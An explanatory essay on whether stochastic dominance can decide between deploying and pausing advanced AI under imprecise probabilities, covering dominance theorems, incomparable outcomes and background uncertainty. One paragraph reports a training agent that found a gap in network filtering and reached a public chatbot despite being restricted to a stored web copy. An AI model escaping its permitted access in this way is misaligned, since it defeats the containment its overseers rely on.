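# Can stochastic dominance settle decisions about AI development without precise probabilities?

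## The choice between deploying and pausing, and the doubt about its probabilities

Decision theory is the study of how to choose between options when their results are uncertain. Its standard rule is to list the possible results of every option, give each result a value and a probability, and take the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. Stochastic dominance is a weaker rule that leaves many pairs of options unranked. It ranks one option above another only if the first is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach at least one, so people with different attitudes to risk can agree on its rankings.

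Companies and governments have to decide whether to deploy more capable AI systems. Such a system might cure diseases, but it might also do irreversible harm. The people who have thought hardest about the probabilities disagree about them by enormous margins, which makes the standard rule hard to apply.

### Release, delay or stop

Suppose a company has trained a system more capable than any on the market. It can release the system now, release it after a fixed delay of, say, a year, or hold it back with no set date until it meets some safety condition. The same choice comes up during training, and most of the real cases from 2026 occurred at that stage.

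In August of that year, one of the two leading American companies, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, continued development, while the other, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, slowed down. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it scores. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run of this kind for longer, until smaller experiments had produced more evidence of alignment (that the model pursues the aims its developers intend).

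A month later OpenAI stopped again. On September 20 an agent in training, which was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI halted that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's condition for restarting, which was that it confirm the gap was closed and attack its own system in search of others. Training resumed on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), so the condition took eleven days to meet.

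Anthropic came to favor delay in November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic also adopted something closer to a pure fixed delay. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable.

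The most ambitious version of the conditional stop is still a proposal. On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may exceed people. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the two did not specify where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

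These pauses lasted days or weeks, and neither company was deciding whether to release a superintelligence. But the options and the reasons on each side had the same structure as they would in that decision.

### What each option puts at risk

Going ahead risks the disaster itself. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote around the same time that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

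Waiting has victims too, though they are harder to see. Amodei's father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts deaths from disease, ageing and other tragedies at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, and holds that a well-aligned superintelligence could prevent a great many of them. A year's delay would lose all 62 million lives only if the system could stop every death from the day of its release, and Bostrom grants that new treatments from systems just short of superintelligence would need long trials before they changed death rates much. Even a small fraction of 62 million is a very large number of people. Bostrom's argument also concerns only people now alive. Someone who gives weight to all the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent will consider the harm from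 the same delay much smaller by comparison.

Pausing can also shrink a company's lead over its rivals. Altman and Brockman said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Losing the lead matters to shareholders, and it matters to everyone else if the company that takes the lead is less careful.

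A fixed delay ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. If the pause instead depends on a safety condition, the company can release early if tests go well and hold back if they go badly. But someone has to choose the condition. If it is too easy to meet, the pause achieves nothing, and if no system can ever meet it, a brief moratorium becomes a permanent ban, which is one of the outcomes that worries Bostrom.

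Bostrom lists many ways a pause can backfire, and several would raise the risk of disaster rather than merely postpone the benefits. Work might move underground or to less scrupulous developers. An exemption for national security might push it into the military, with less outside scrutiny. Or companies might stop training large models while chips and algorithms kept improving. Capability would then jump much faster after the pause than it would have without one, and society would have had no practice with the systems in between. Bostrom assigns no probabilities to these outcomes, and he also mentions effects that could lower the risk, such as more money for safety research. The list doesn't show that pausing is a mistake, but it does mean that a pause can't be treated as a safe baseline with zero risk. The question is whether the risk would be lower after a pause, and by how much.

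Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues against a full pause on the grounds that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. A reader who doubted that safe development is possible would reach a different conclusion.

### How far apart the estimates lie

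People disagree widely about how likely the disaster is. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats catastrophe as nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Amodei, by contrast, thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

Surveys of AI researchers add estimates between the extremes but do not narrow the range much. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and reported the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked one group for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean about 16%, so a minority with very high estimates raised the average. A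 second group gave a median of 10% on a narrower question, which asked about the same outcome arising because humans could not control advanced AI.

That second figure should worry anyone who wants to put survey answers into a formula. Extinction through loss of control is one way for AI to cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual need have contradicted themselves. Still, if rewording the question to describe a narrower event can double the median, the answers are probably not precise to within a few percentage points. The survey also predates the systems of 2026, and experts at building AI are not necessarily skilled at forecasting its effects on the world.

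For many risks, one can count past cases instead of relying on opinion. Insurers can price house fires because they can count how many similar houses burn in a year. There is no such record of superintelligence launches, and a record of ordinary releases is a poor substitute. If each of a hundred releases carried a 3% risk of catastrophe, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so a hundred releases without a catastrophe would be only moderate evidence against a risk of that size. Those releases would also be of weaker systems, and the worry is that the next system differs from them in the ways that matter.

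Amodei thinks it is wrong to treat AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how carefully people build the systems. If he is right, there is no single probability to estimate. The risk of releasing a system today would differ from the risk of releasing it after a year of good safety work, or after a year in which only the careful companies paused.

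Incidents like the one on September 20 are part of the evidence. One person sees in it a safety argument that failed in a way its writers had not foreseen, while another sees a company that found the flaw and stopped. The philosopher Hilary Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases like this, where there is evidence on both sides and it is unclear how to weigh it.

### One calculation, two verdicts

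Five terms are needed to state the difficulty exactly, and most of them come from a medical example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. A doctor can prescribe a drug that is certain to partially cure the patient, which is worth 90 on some scale of value, or a drug that is equally likely to cure him completely, worth 100, or kill him, worth −100.

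- A prospect is an option described by its possible payoffs and their probabilities. The second drug is the prospect of a one-half chance of 100 and a one-half chance of −100.
- A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The doctor's credence that the second drug will kill is 0.5.
- The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For the second drug that is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, so the first drug wins, 90 to 0.
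- A credal set is the set of all probability assignments that a person's evidence leaves open. If the doctor's studies conflict, and support any chance of death from 30% to 60%, her credal set contains every assignment in that range.
- A utility function is a rule that gives each payoff a number, whose expectation the agent then maximises; its shape expresses the agent's attitude to risk. Offered a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, most people would refuse, although the expected number of years is the same either way. A utility function on which each extra year counts for a little less than the one before makes sense of the refusal.

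The doctor can know what to prescribe without narrowing her wide credal set. At any probability between 30% and 60%, the second drug's expected value is between 40 and −20, well below 90.

Imprecise probabilities may matter more in the AI decision. In an invented example, a successful release now is worth 100, a successful release after a year's delay is worth 90 because the benefits come late, and a disaster is worth −1,000 whenever it happens. If *p* is the probability of disaster from releasing now, and a year of safety work would halve it, then releasing now has an expected value of 100 − 1,100*p* and waiting has one of 90 − 545*p*.

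| Probability of disaster if released now | Expected value of releasing now | Expected value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.0 | 84.6 |
| 2% | 78.0 | 79.1 |
| 3% | 67.0 | 73.7 |

The better choice changes from deploying to pausing when the estimated risk rises above about 1.8%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should therefore deploy and someone who puts it at 3% should pause, but no evidence now available could show which of them is right. Estimates in the surveys differ by far more than these two do.

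The threshold depends on the other assumptions. If the year of work removes only a tenth of the risk, releasing now comes out ahead as long as *p* is below about 8.4%. If the year removes none of the risk, because rivals caught up or the pause backfired, releasing now always comes out ahead. If the disaster is ten times worse, the threshold drops to about 0.2%, and the company would need to know *p* to within a fraction of a percentage point. In general, the more an outcome matters, the more a small error in its probability shifts the expected value, and the probabilities of such outcomes are also the hardest to estimate precisely.

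Suppose the company admits that its credal set runs from 1% to 3%. Philosophers have offered several views on what it should do, but two of them give little help. One is that it is indeterminate which option the company ought to choose. The other is that the company may choose any option that comes out best under at least one probability in the set, so it may either release or wait. Andreas Mogensen has raised the worry that such a rule, applied to choices with large and distant consequences, permits nearly everything.

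Two people can agree on every fact and probability and still disagree about what to do, because their attitudes to risk differ. The table uses the payoffs as they stand. A more cautious person might use a utility function that keeps 100 and 90 as they are but turns the −1,000 into −2,000, which lowers the threshold to just under 1%. That person would wait at a probability of 1%, where the table favours release.

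A principle that held for every reasonable attitude to risk would settle that second disagreement, but it would not supply the missing value of *p*. Can a principle weaker than expected value still rank releasing against waiting when nobody can defend the value of *p* that expected value requires?

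## What stochastic dominance says and why it is widely accepted

To test for stochastic dominance, pick a level of value, work out how likely each option is to reach it, and then do the same for every other level. Write Pr(A ≥ x) for the probability that option A yields a payoff of at least x. Option A dominates option B when

- Pr(A ≥ x) ≥ Pr(B ≥ x) for every x, and
- Pr(A ≥ x) > Pr(B ≥ x) for at least one x.

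Economists usually write the same condition with cumulative distribution functions. An option's cumulative distribution function, F(x), is the probability that its payoff is x or less, so a lower curve is better. A dominates B when A's curve is never above B's and is somewhere below it. If the curves cross, neither option dominates.

In *Exceeding Expectations* (2019), the philosopher Christian Tarsney illustrates the test with two tickets on the same fair coin toss. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails, and each pays nothing otherwise. Both tickets are certain to pay at least $0, and both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1. Only the Tails ticket has any chance of paying $2, so it dominates the Heads ticket.

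If the coin lands heads, though, the Tails ticket pays nothing, while the other ticket pays a dollar. The Tails ticket therefore fails a stricter test, statewise dominance, which requires an option to do at least as well as the alternative in every possible state and better in at least one.

Second-order dominance is a looser test. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) defines it using only utility functions that are increasing and concave, meaning that each extra unit of payoff adds no more utility than the one before. These are the utility functions of people who dislike risk. Between a sure $50 and a coin flip for $100 or nothing, neither option first-order dominates the other, because the sure $50 is likelier to pay at least $50 and only the flip can pay $100. But nobody who dislikes risk would prefer the flip, so the sure $50 second-order dominates it. Someone who enjoys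 gambling could still prefer the flip. Philosophers who write "stochastic dominance" without a qualifier usually mean the first-order relation.

### Agreement among everyone who prefers more

Dominance matters to people with different attitudes to risk because of a theorem that Josef Hadar and William Russell, and independently Giora Hanoch and Haim Levy, published in 1969. Under the theorem, one option first-order dominates another exactly when every expected-utility maximiser who assigns higher utility to better payoffs prefers it. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) points out that this approach restricts the decision-makers but not the shape of the probability distributions.

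The proof is short when there are finitely many payoffs. List them from worst to best as x₀, x₁, …, xₙ. The expected utility of option A is then

E[u(A)] = u(x₀) + Σₖ [u(xₖ) − u(xₖ₋₁)] × Pr(A ≥ xₖ), with k running from 1 to n.

An agent who chooses A is sure of at least the worst payoff, x₀. She also gains the step in utility from x₀ to x₁ with the probability that A yields at least x₁, the step from x₁ to x₂ with the probability that A yields at least x₂, and so on. Every step is positive because she prefers more. If A dominates B, each of these probabilities is at least as high for A as for B, and at least one is higher, so A has the higher expected utility. This holds whatever the sizes of the steps, so two people who disagree wildly about them will still both rank A above B.

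If B is more likely than A to reach some level, someone who gets nearly all her utility from reaching that level will prefer B, even if A is ahead at every other level. The proof in *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) uses the limiting case, a utility function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a single threshold. So if A falls behind at even one level, people who want to reach higher levels won't all prefer it.

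The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) gives the same explanation for why stochastic dominance is popular in economics. Economists routinely assume that people prefer more to less and maximise expected utility, and under those assumptions switching to a dominating option makes everyone better off.

This would help with the AI decision because, if one option dominated, a person who counts a disaster as −1,000 and a more cautious person who counts it as −2,000 would both have to choose it. They would not need a common scale, because stochastic dominance depends only on the order of the payoffs, as Tarsney notes.

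The theorem makes the exact values of u irrelevant, but a claim that one option dominates another is still a claim about probabilities. Tarsney assumes throughout that agents can assign precise probabilities to everything that bears on the choice. The definition requires less, because one can sometimes establish that one probability is at least as high as another without knowing either. For example, a ticket that wins on any red card is at least as likely to win as one that wins only on diamonds, whatever the deck contains. Such comparisons may or may not hold across a whole credal set.

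### The argument from rearranged states

The case for obeying dominance can start by comparing the two tickets with a third that pays $2 on heads and nothing on tails. The third ticket is better than the Heads ticket because it pays $2 instead of $1 on heads and the same on tails. It also has the same prospect as the Tails ticket, a 50% chance of $2. If only the prospect matters, the Tails ticket is as good as the third ticket, and therefore better than the Heads ticket.

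One premise here is statewise dominance itself. The philosopher Jeffrey Russell defends it in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* on the ground that any point in favour of the losing option is at least as strong a point in favour of the winner. But the principle has a well-known exception, which applies to the AI decision. Suppose a company can release a system now or wait a year, a disaster would be equally bad either way, and success is worth slightly more now. If the two states of the world are "disaster" and "no disaster", releasing now ties in one and wins in the other, so it seems to dominate. This reasoning is bad because the choice affects whether disaster happens. Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, therefore restricts statewise principles to states that do not depend on what the agent chooses. A sound list of states must describe things like how hard the system is to align, which are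 the same whether the company releases it or waits.

The argument also needs the premise that two options with the same prospect are equally good. Russell calls this Stochasticism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the axioms behind expected utility theory. Someone might object that she prefers winning on heads to winning on tails. Tarsney replies that the two wins then have different values, and her description of the payoffs should include the difference. Once it does, the Tails ticket may no longer dominate. The reply works, but it makes the premise depend on a complete description of everything the agent cares about.

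Finally, the argument requires that a suitable rearrangement exist whenever one option stochastically dominates another, and one always does when payoffs are on a single numerical scale. To construct it, we can divide each option's probability into many equal slices, sort the slices from worst payoff to best, and pair them by rank. The dominating option's slice is at least as good in every pair, so treating each pair as a state of the world gives statewise dominance.

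Tarsney also gives an argument that doesn't require rearranging. Suppose someone justifies choosing a dominated option by pointing to how well it might turn out. The dominating option is at least as likely to turn out that well. If she points instead to how badly the dominating option might turn out, the option she chose is at least as likely to turn out that badly. It's hard to see what else she could appeal to.

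Several rival theories of rational choice obey stochastic dominance. Expected utility theory does so as long as utility increases with payoff, by the theorem above. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory lets a cautious person give extra weight to bad outcomes in a way that no utility function can reproduce. In the formula, it replaces each Pr(A ≥ xₖ) with a function of that probability. Someone whose function is the square, for instance, treats a 50% chance of reaching a level as if it were 25%. Because the function increases with the probability, the option more likely to reach a given level still gets the higher value there, so the theory obeys dominance. John Quiggin's rank-dependent theory obeys it for the same reason. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) adds a version of weighted-linear utility theory to the list.

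The best-known exception was the original version of prospect theory, a psychological model of how people actually choose under risk. It allowed violations of stochastic dominance, and Tarsney reports that a later version replaced it largely for that reason. He knows of no widely discussed theory of how people *should* choose that violates the principle.

### A minimum standard or a complete theory

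This agreement covers only the principle that one should never choose an option that another available option dominates. The principle rules out some options but doesn't rank the rest, so a person can accept it and still rank those by expected utility. Tarsney defends a much stronger thesis, that dominance is the only requirement of rational choice under uncertainty, so any option that no alternative dominates is permissible.

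Suppose only the number of lives saved matters, and a rescuer must choose between a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 51% chance of saving 10. For any number from 11 to 1,000, the large rescue has a 50% chance of saving at least that many people, while the small rescue has no chance. But for any number from 1 to 10, the small rescue is one percentage point more likely to save at least that many, so neither option dominates. The strong thesis on its own therefore permits the rescuer to choose the small rescue. Tarsney agrees that this would be the wrong choice.

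Sempere, in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls the strong thesis absurd because it leaves so many pairs of options unranked, and proposes dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. Suppose one gamble pays 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, 4 with probability ⅛ and so on, and a second pays double those amounts with the same probabilities. Both expected values are infinite, so expected value cannot rank the gambles, but dominance favours the second. For example, the second gamble is certain to pay at least 2, while the first has only an even chance of doing so.

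The standard axioms of expected utility are equally permissive about any single choice, as Tarsney observes. In a choice between two options, some increasing utility function permits an agent to take either one, unless the other dominates it. But the axioms, unlike the strong thesis, also constrain the agent's choices taken together. To prefer the small rescue, she must value saving 1,000 people at less than 1.02 times the value of saving 10 (0.51 ÷ 0.50 = 1.02), and she must apply that valuation in every other choice she makes.

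So Sempere's complaint looks right unless something else narrows the range of permissible options. Tarsney thinks uncertainty about the rest of the world narrows it, by creating dominance relations that the options do not have on their own. The modest principle does not depend on this uncertainty.

### Outcomes that resist comparison

Both versions assume that the agent can rank the payoffs. But a person might compare a future with long lives and little political freedom to one with short lives and much political freedom, and neither prefer one nor consider them equal. A sign of this attitude is that slightly improving one future does not make her prefer it. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) uses this attitude to construct a puzzle now known as opaque sweetening.

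In Doody's version, a coin toss has decided which of two closed boxes holds a skiing voucher and which holds a beach voucher. Someone has then added $20 to the larger box. You have no preference between the holidays, and adding $20 to either would not make you prefer it.

| | Coin landed heads | Coin landed tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Skiing + $20 | Beach + $20 |
| Regular box | Beach | Skiing |

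The larger box offers the same chances of the same holidays, plus $20, so it stochastically dominates the regular box. But you know that, however the coin landed, you do not prefer the larger box's contents to the regular box's, so it is unclear how rationality could require you to take the larger box.

Philosophers disagree about this choice. Miriam Schoenfield holds that you may take either box, as do Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield. Hare cautiously favors taking the money. Ralf Bader defended stochastic dominance in 2018, and Tarsney and colleagues credit him with stressing that the state-by-state principle conflicts with one that far more people accept. This conflict is a reason to doubt the state-by-state principle, but it won't persuade anyone who already finds that principle the more obvious of the two.

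Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, challenge a defence of taking either box. The defence is that you may defer to your better-informed self, who will look into both boxes and not prefer the larger one's contents. They respond with a simpler case, in which you choose between getting sugar if a coin lands heads and getting sugar if it lands tails. Your informed self will certainly prefer one of these to the other, but before the toss you should be indifferent. So knowing in advance what attitude your informed self will have is not always a reason to adopt it now.

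They also give a positive argument. Call a person coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes if she does not care which goes with heads and which with tails. Anyone should be coin-flip indifferent between an apple and poison, where one outcome is better in every respect, and likewise between an orange and poison. Now spread the apple, the orange and the poison over three equally likely states, and swap two of them at a time:

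1. Swap the apple with the poison.
2. Swap the poison with the orange.
3. Swap the apple with the poison again.

Each swap leaves the outcome in one state unchanged. The sure-thing principle tells an agent to ignore states in which her options give the same result, so no swap matters to her. After the last swap, the poison is back where it started and the apple and the orange have changed places, so she must be coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange, even if she cannot compare them. The same reasoning applies to the holidays: swapping the vouchers in the regular box doesn't change its worth, and after the swap the larger box is better by $20 in both states.

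The argument is a good one for people who accept the sure-thing principle. That principle typically fails in theories like Buchak's, so people who accept her theory, and who follow stochastic dominance when the outcomes are sums of money, would need another reason to follow it here.

A separate difficulty concerns the definition. Russell shows that the usual test gives wrong answers when some outcomes are incomparable. Inga wants good coffee and a quiet room, and cannot say which matters more. One café gives her both two-thirds of the time and is closed the other third, which ruins her day. A second café gives her both a third of the time, coffee alone a third of the time, and quiet alone a third of the time. Taking each outcome in turn, the first café is at least as likely to provide something that good:

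| At least as good as | First café | Second café |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Coffee alone | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Quiet alone | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The first café dominates by the usual test, even though it is the only one that could produce the worst outcome. We can't sort and pair the slices here as we could with numbers. Russell repairs the test for such cases by checking sets of outcomes as well as single ones. The first café has a two-thirds chance of providing coffee, quiet or both, while the second is certain to provide at least one, so the first no longer dominates. The larger box in Hare's puzzle still passes the repaired test. Anyone who treats the benefits of AI as incomparable in kind should use this version, since an option can dominate by the usual test despite a greater chance of disaster.

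One could also deny that outcomes are ever incomparable. Tarsney and colleagues argue for this with an example of two people, each of whom might become an artist or a banker. In the first lottery, a coin flip decides which person becomes the artist and which the banker. In the second, both become slightly better-off artists on heads, and both become bankers on tails. Each person has a better prospect in the second lottery. But if the two lives are incomparable, no possible result of the second lottery is better overall than any possible result of the first. It seems odd that a lottery could be better when none of its results is, and Tarsney and colleagues call the principle that rules this out Negative Dominance.

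*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) derives a similar conflict from expected values. If outcomes are scored on two dimensions, a coin flip between (4, −2) and (−2, 4) has an average of (1, 1). That average beats (0, 0) on both dimensions, although neither of the two possible results does.

Francis and Gustafsson would give up Negative Dominance. They imagine choosing between a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days' holiday and a coin flip between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5. The flip averages $150,000 and 30 days, so it seems reasonable to prefer the sure package to the flip without preferring it to either of the flip's two possible outcomes. We can keep stochastic dominance on either view, because the puzzle of the boxes never arises if all outcomes are comparable.

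### Why releasing and waiting come out unranked

None of this helps when neither option dominates, which is normally the case in the AI decision. In the invented example, with its payoffs of 100, 90 and −1,000, suppose everyone agrees that the chance of disaster is 2% for releasing now and 1% for waiting.

| Chance of a payoff of at least | Releasing now | Waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 100% | 100% |
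| 90 | 98% | 99% |
| 100 | 98% | 0% |

Waiting gives a higher chance of an outcome of at least 90, but releasing gives a higher chance of at least 100, so the cumulative curves cross. The equivalence theorem then implies that some people who all prefer more to less will disagree about which option is better. Someone who cares almost entirely about avoiding disaster will wait, while someone who cares almost entirely about getting the full benefits on time will release.

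Better forecasts would not make either option dominant. The curves would still cross if the 2% were any other probability above zero, however precisely known, as long as waiting removes some of the risk and some of the benefit. In any choice between two options, neither dominates if one has the higher chance of both the best outcome and the worst. Releasing would dominate if the year of waiting did not reduce the risk, and waiting would dominate if it did not reduce the benefit.

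Second-order dominance can rank options that first-order dominance cannot, but it sets aside the preferences of anyone willing to gamble. At a 2% risk, waiting has both the smaller chance of disaster and the higher expected value, and in this example that is enough for everyone who dislikes risk to prefer it. The result holds only when the risk is above about 1.8%, the same threshold above which waiting has the higher expected value. A company that cannot say whether its risk is above or below 1.8% therefore cannot use the result.

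The modest principle therefore rules out neither option, and under the strong thesis the company may choose either. This conclusion is based only on the payoffs of the two options. Tarsney's theorems apply when an agent also counts the value of everything else in the world and is uncertain about that value too.

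## How uncertainty about the rest of the world creates dominance

Tarsney divides the value of an outcome into two parts. The simple payoff is the value that an option itself adds or removes, and the background payoff is the value of everything that the choice does not affect. Tarsney gives the example of a young investor whose only goal is to be as rich as possible when she retires at 65. If she buys shares in a fund, her simple payoff is what those shares will be worth then, and her background payoff is what all her other assets will be worth.

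She does not know either amount in advance. Background uncertainty is uncertainty about the background payoff, which is assumed to be independent of which option she chooses and how well that option turns out. If her total payoff is also the sum of the two, a fund that earns $1,000 more than its rival leaves her $1,000 richer whether her other assets are worth $10,000 or $1 million. It may therefore seem that she can ignore the background.

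But background uncertainty can make one option stochastically dominate another when neither dominates on simple payoffs alone. Tarsney discovered this independently of the economists Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz, who proved a very general version of it in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*.

### The Basic Gamble

Suppose you can either do nothing or take what Tarsney calls the Basic Gamble, an action that is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death. All the lives count equally and nothing else matters. The gamble's expected value is half a life saved, but neither option dominates, because the gamble is more likely to yield at least 2 and doing nothing is more likely to yield at least 0.

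The total value of the world is the background payoff plus the payoff from your choice. Your uncertainty about the background can be described by a probability density, a curve whose area over any interval is the probability that the background payoff lies there. If you do nothing, the same curve describes the total. If you take the gamble, the curve for the total is the sum of two half-height copies of the original, one shifted two units to the right and the other shifted one unit to the left.

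Pick any level *x*. The gamble can make a difference to whether the total reaches *x* in only two ways.

- It helps if the background falls short of *x* by no more than 2 and the gamble saves two lives. The probability of this is ½ × Pr(*x* − 2 ≤ background < *x*).
- It hurts if the background reaches *x* with less than 1 to spare and the gamble causes a death. The probability of this is ½ × Pr(*x* ≤ background < *x* + 1).

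The halves cancel, so the gamble has the better chance of reaching *x* if and only if the background is more likely to lie in the two units just below *x* than in the one unit just above it.

If the density were flat around *x*, the lower stretch would be twice as likely as the upper one, because it is twice as wide. Where the density falls as value increases, the lower stretch is taller as well as wider. The upper stretch can be more likely only on the left side of the curve, where the density is rising and the upper stretch is taller. But if the density never changes by more than a factor of two within any three units, the upper stretch can't be tall enough to make up for being half as wide. The gamble then has a better chance of reaching each level, so it dominates.

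For a numerical example, we can use a Laplace distribution, which is two exponential curves back to back. Its density at a distance *d* from the centre is proportional to e^(−*d*/*b*), where the scale *b* measures its spread. With a centre of 0 and a scale of 10, the density changes by a factor of only about 1.35 over three units.

| Total payoff of at least | Doing nothing | Basic Gamble |
|---|---|---|
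| −20 | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| −10 | 81.6% | 82.3% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 52.2% |
| 10 | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| 20 | 6.8% | 7.2% |

The gamble keeps its advantage further out. At every level below −1, it reduces the chance of falling short of that level by about 4%, and at every level above 2, it raises the chance of reaching that level by about 6%. These proportions stay constant, so the two cumulative curves never cross. Where the background is centred doesn't matter, since shifting it moves both options' totals by the same amount.

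A cautious person might have refused the gamble on its own, perhaps because her utility drops sharply just below zero. Once she includes her uncertainty about the rest of the world, she no longer knows whether a death would take the total across that drop. Wherever her utility function has such a drop, the gamble is more likely to lift the total above it than to push the total below it.

The background does not change what the gamble does in any state of the world, and in half of those states the gamble still ends a life. So the argument applies only to someone who cares about the total. If she cares only about the lives her own action saves or ends, the background payoff is not part of her outcome, and stochastic dominance still does not rank the gamble.

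### Why thin tails are not enough

With a Laplace background, the Basic Gamble dominates once the scale exceeds about 2.08. At that scale, 95% of the probability lies within about six lives of the centre, which is very little uncertainty about the whole world.

A normal distribution (a bell curve) doesn't create dominance, however wide it is. Suppose its standard deviation is 10. The gamble then has the better chance of reaching each level down to about −48, but the worse chance for levels below that. The chance of a total that low is less than one in a million, but dominance requires the better chance at every level, however unlikely. The density of a normal distribution changes by a larger proportion per unit the further we move from the centre, so somewhere on the left it rises too steeply for dominance. Making the distribution wider only moves that point further out.

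The background therefore needs large tails, meaning tails that shrink no faster than exponentially. Tarsney's exact condition is that the proportional rate of change of the background's density β, |β′(*x*)| ÷ β(*x*), never exceeds some fixed number. A Laplace distribution with scale *b* meets this condition because its rate is 1/*b* everywhere, while a normal distribution fails it because its rate grows without limit. Tarsney treats large tails as a very good approximate criterion, because some backgrounds that break the condition in one small region still create nearly as much dominance.

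A general argument from *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* also applies to the Basic Gamble. A very cautious person with the utility function −e^(−*x*) gets a utility of −1 from doing nothing and an expected utility of about −1.43 from the gamble, so she refuses it. Adding an independent background Z multiplies both numbers by the same factor, the expectation of e^(−Z). If that factor is finite, as it is for every normal distribution, she still refuses. Because she prefers more lives to fewer, her refusal means that the gamble does not dominate.

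If the background has a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10, the factor is infinite. Both of her expected utilities become minus infinity, and she can no longer use them to compare the options. The claim that everyone who prefers more will agree therefore holds only for people whose expected utilities remain finite, and a large-tailed background excludes some of the most cautious people. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz suggest considering only utility functions that are bounded or that grow no faster than some polynomial. They point out that no observation could show that a person's utility function falls outside this class, because on any interval, however long, some function in the class matches hers exactly.

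A bounded background can't make the gamble dominant either. If the background value can't go below some floor, the gamble's worst possible total is one unit lower than the worst possible total from doing nothing, however widely the background is spread above that floor.

### Some noise is always enough

The Basic Gamble is a single example with convenient numbers, but the three economists' main theorem covers any two gambles A and B with finite expected values. If A's expected value is higher, there is some random quantity Z, independent of both, such that A + Z stochastically dominates B + Z. This holds even if A has a worse worst case, a lower best case and a much greater variance.

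The proof begins with a fact about expected values. The difference between the expected values of A and B equals the area under the curve

Δ(*x*) = Pr(A ≥ *x*) − Pr(B ≥ *x*),

where any part of the curve below zero counts as negative area. Δ(*x*) is A's advantage at level *x*, so if A has the higher expected value, its advantages add up to more than its disadvantages. Adding Z replaces the advantage at each level with a weighted average of the advantages at other levels. If we could give all levels equal weight, A would come out ahead everywhere.

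No probability distribution spreads its weight equally over an infinite line, though, so the economists had to construct one that comes close enough at every level. They begin with very wide normal noise, which puts A ahead in the middle but can leave tiny deficits far out in the tails, as with the Basic Gamble. To cover those deficits, they add a second kind of noise with a small probability ε. This leaves smaller deficits, which they cover by adding two such terms with a probability of about ε², three with about ε³, and so on. The method comes from work by Imre Ruzsa and Gábor Székely. If the normal part is wide enough, ε can be as small as one likes, so the finished noise can look almost exactly normal, with nearly all the difference in the tails.

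The noise needed to create dominance is modest by household finance standards. A coin flip that wins $12 or loses $10 has an expected gain of $1. Noise with a standard deviation of $3,525 is enough to make the flip dominate doing nothing, and 99% of that noise is an ordinary normal distribution. For a flip that wins $100 or loses $50, a standard deviation of $4,551 is enough. The economists compare risks of this size with the risk of losing a job or fluctuations in the price of a house.

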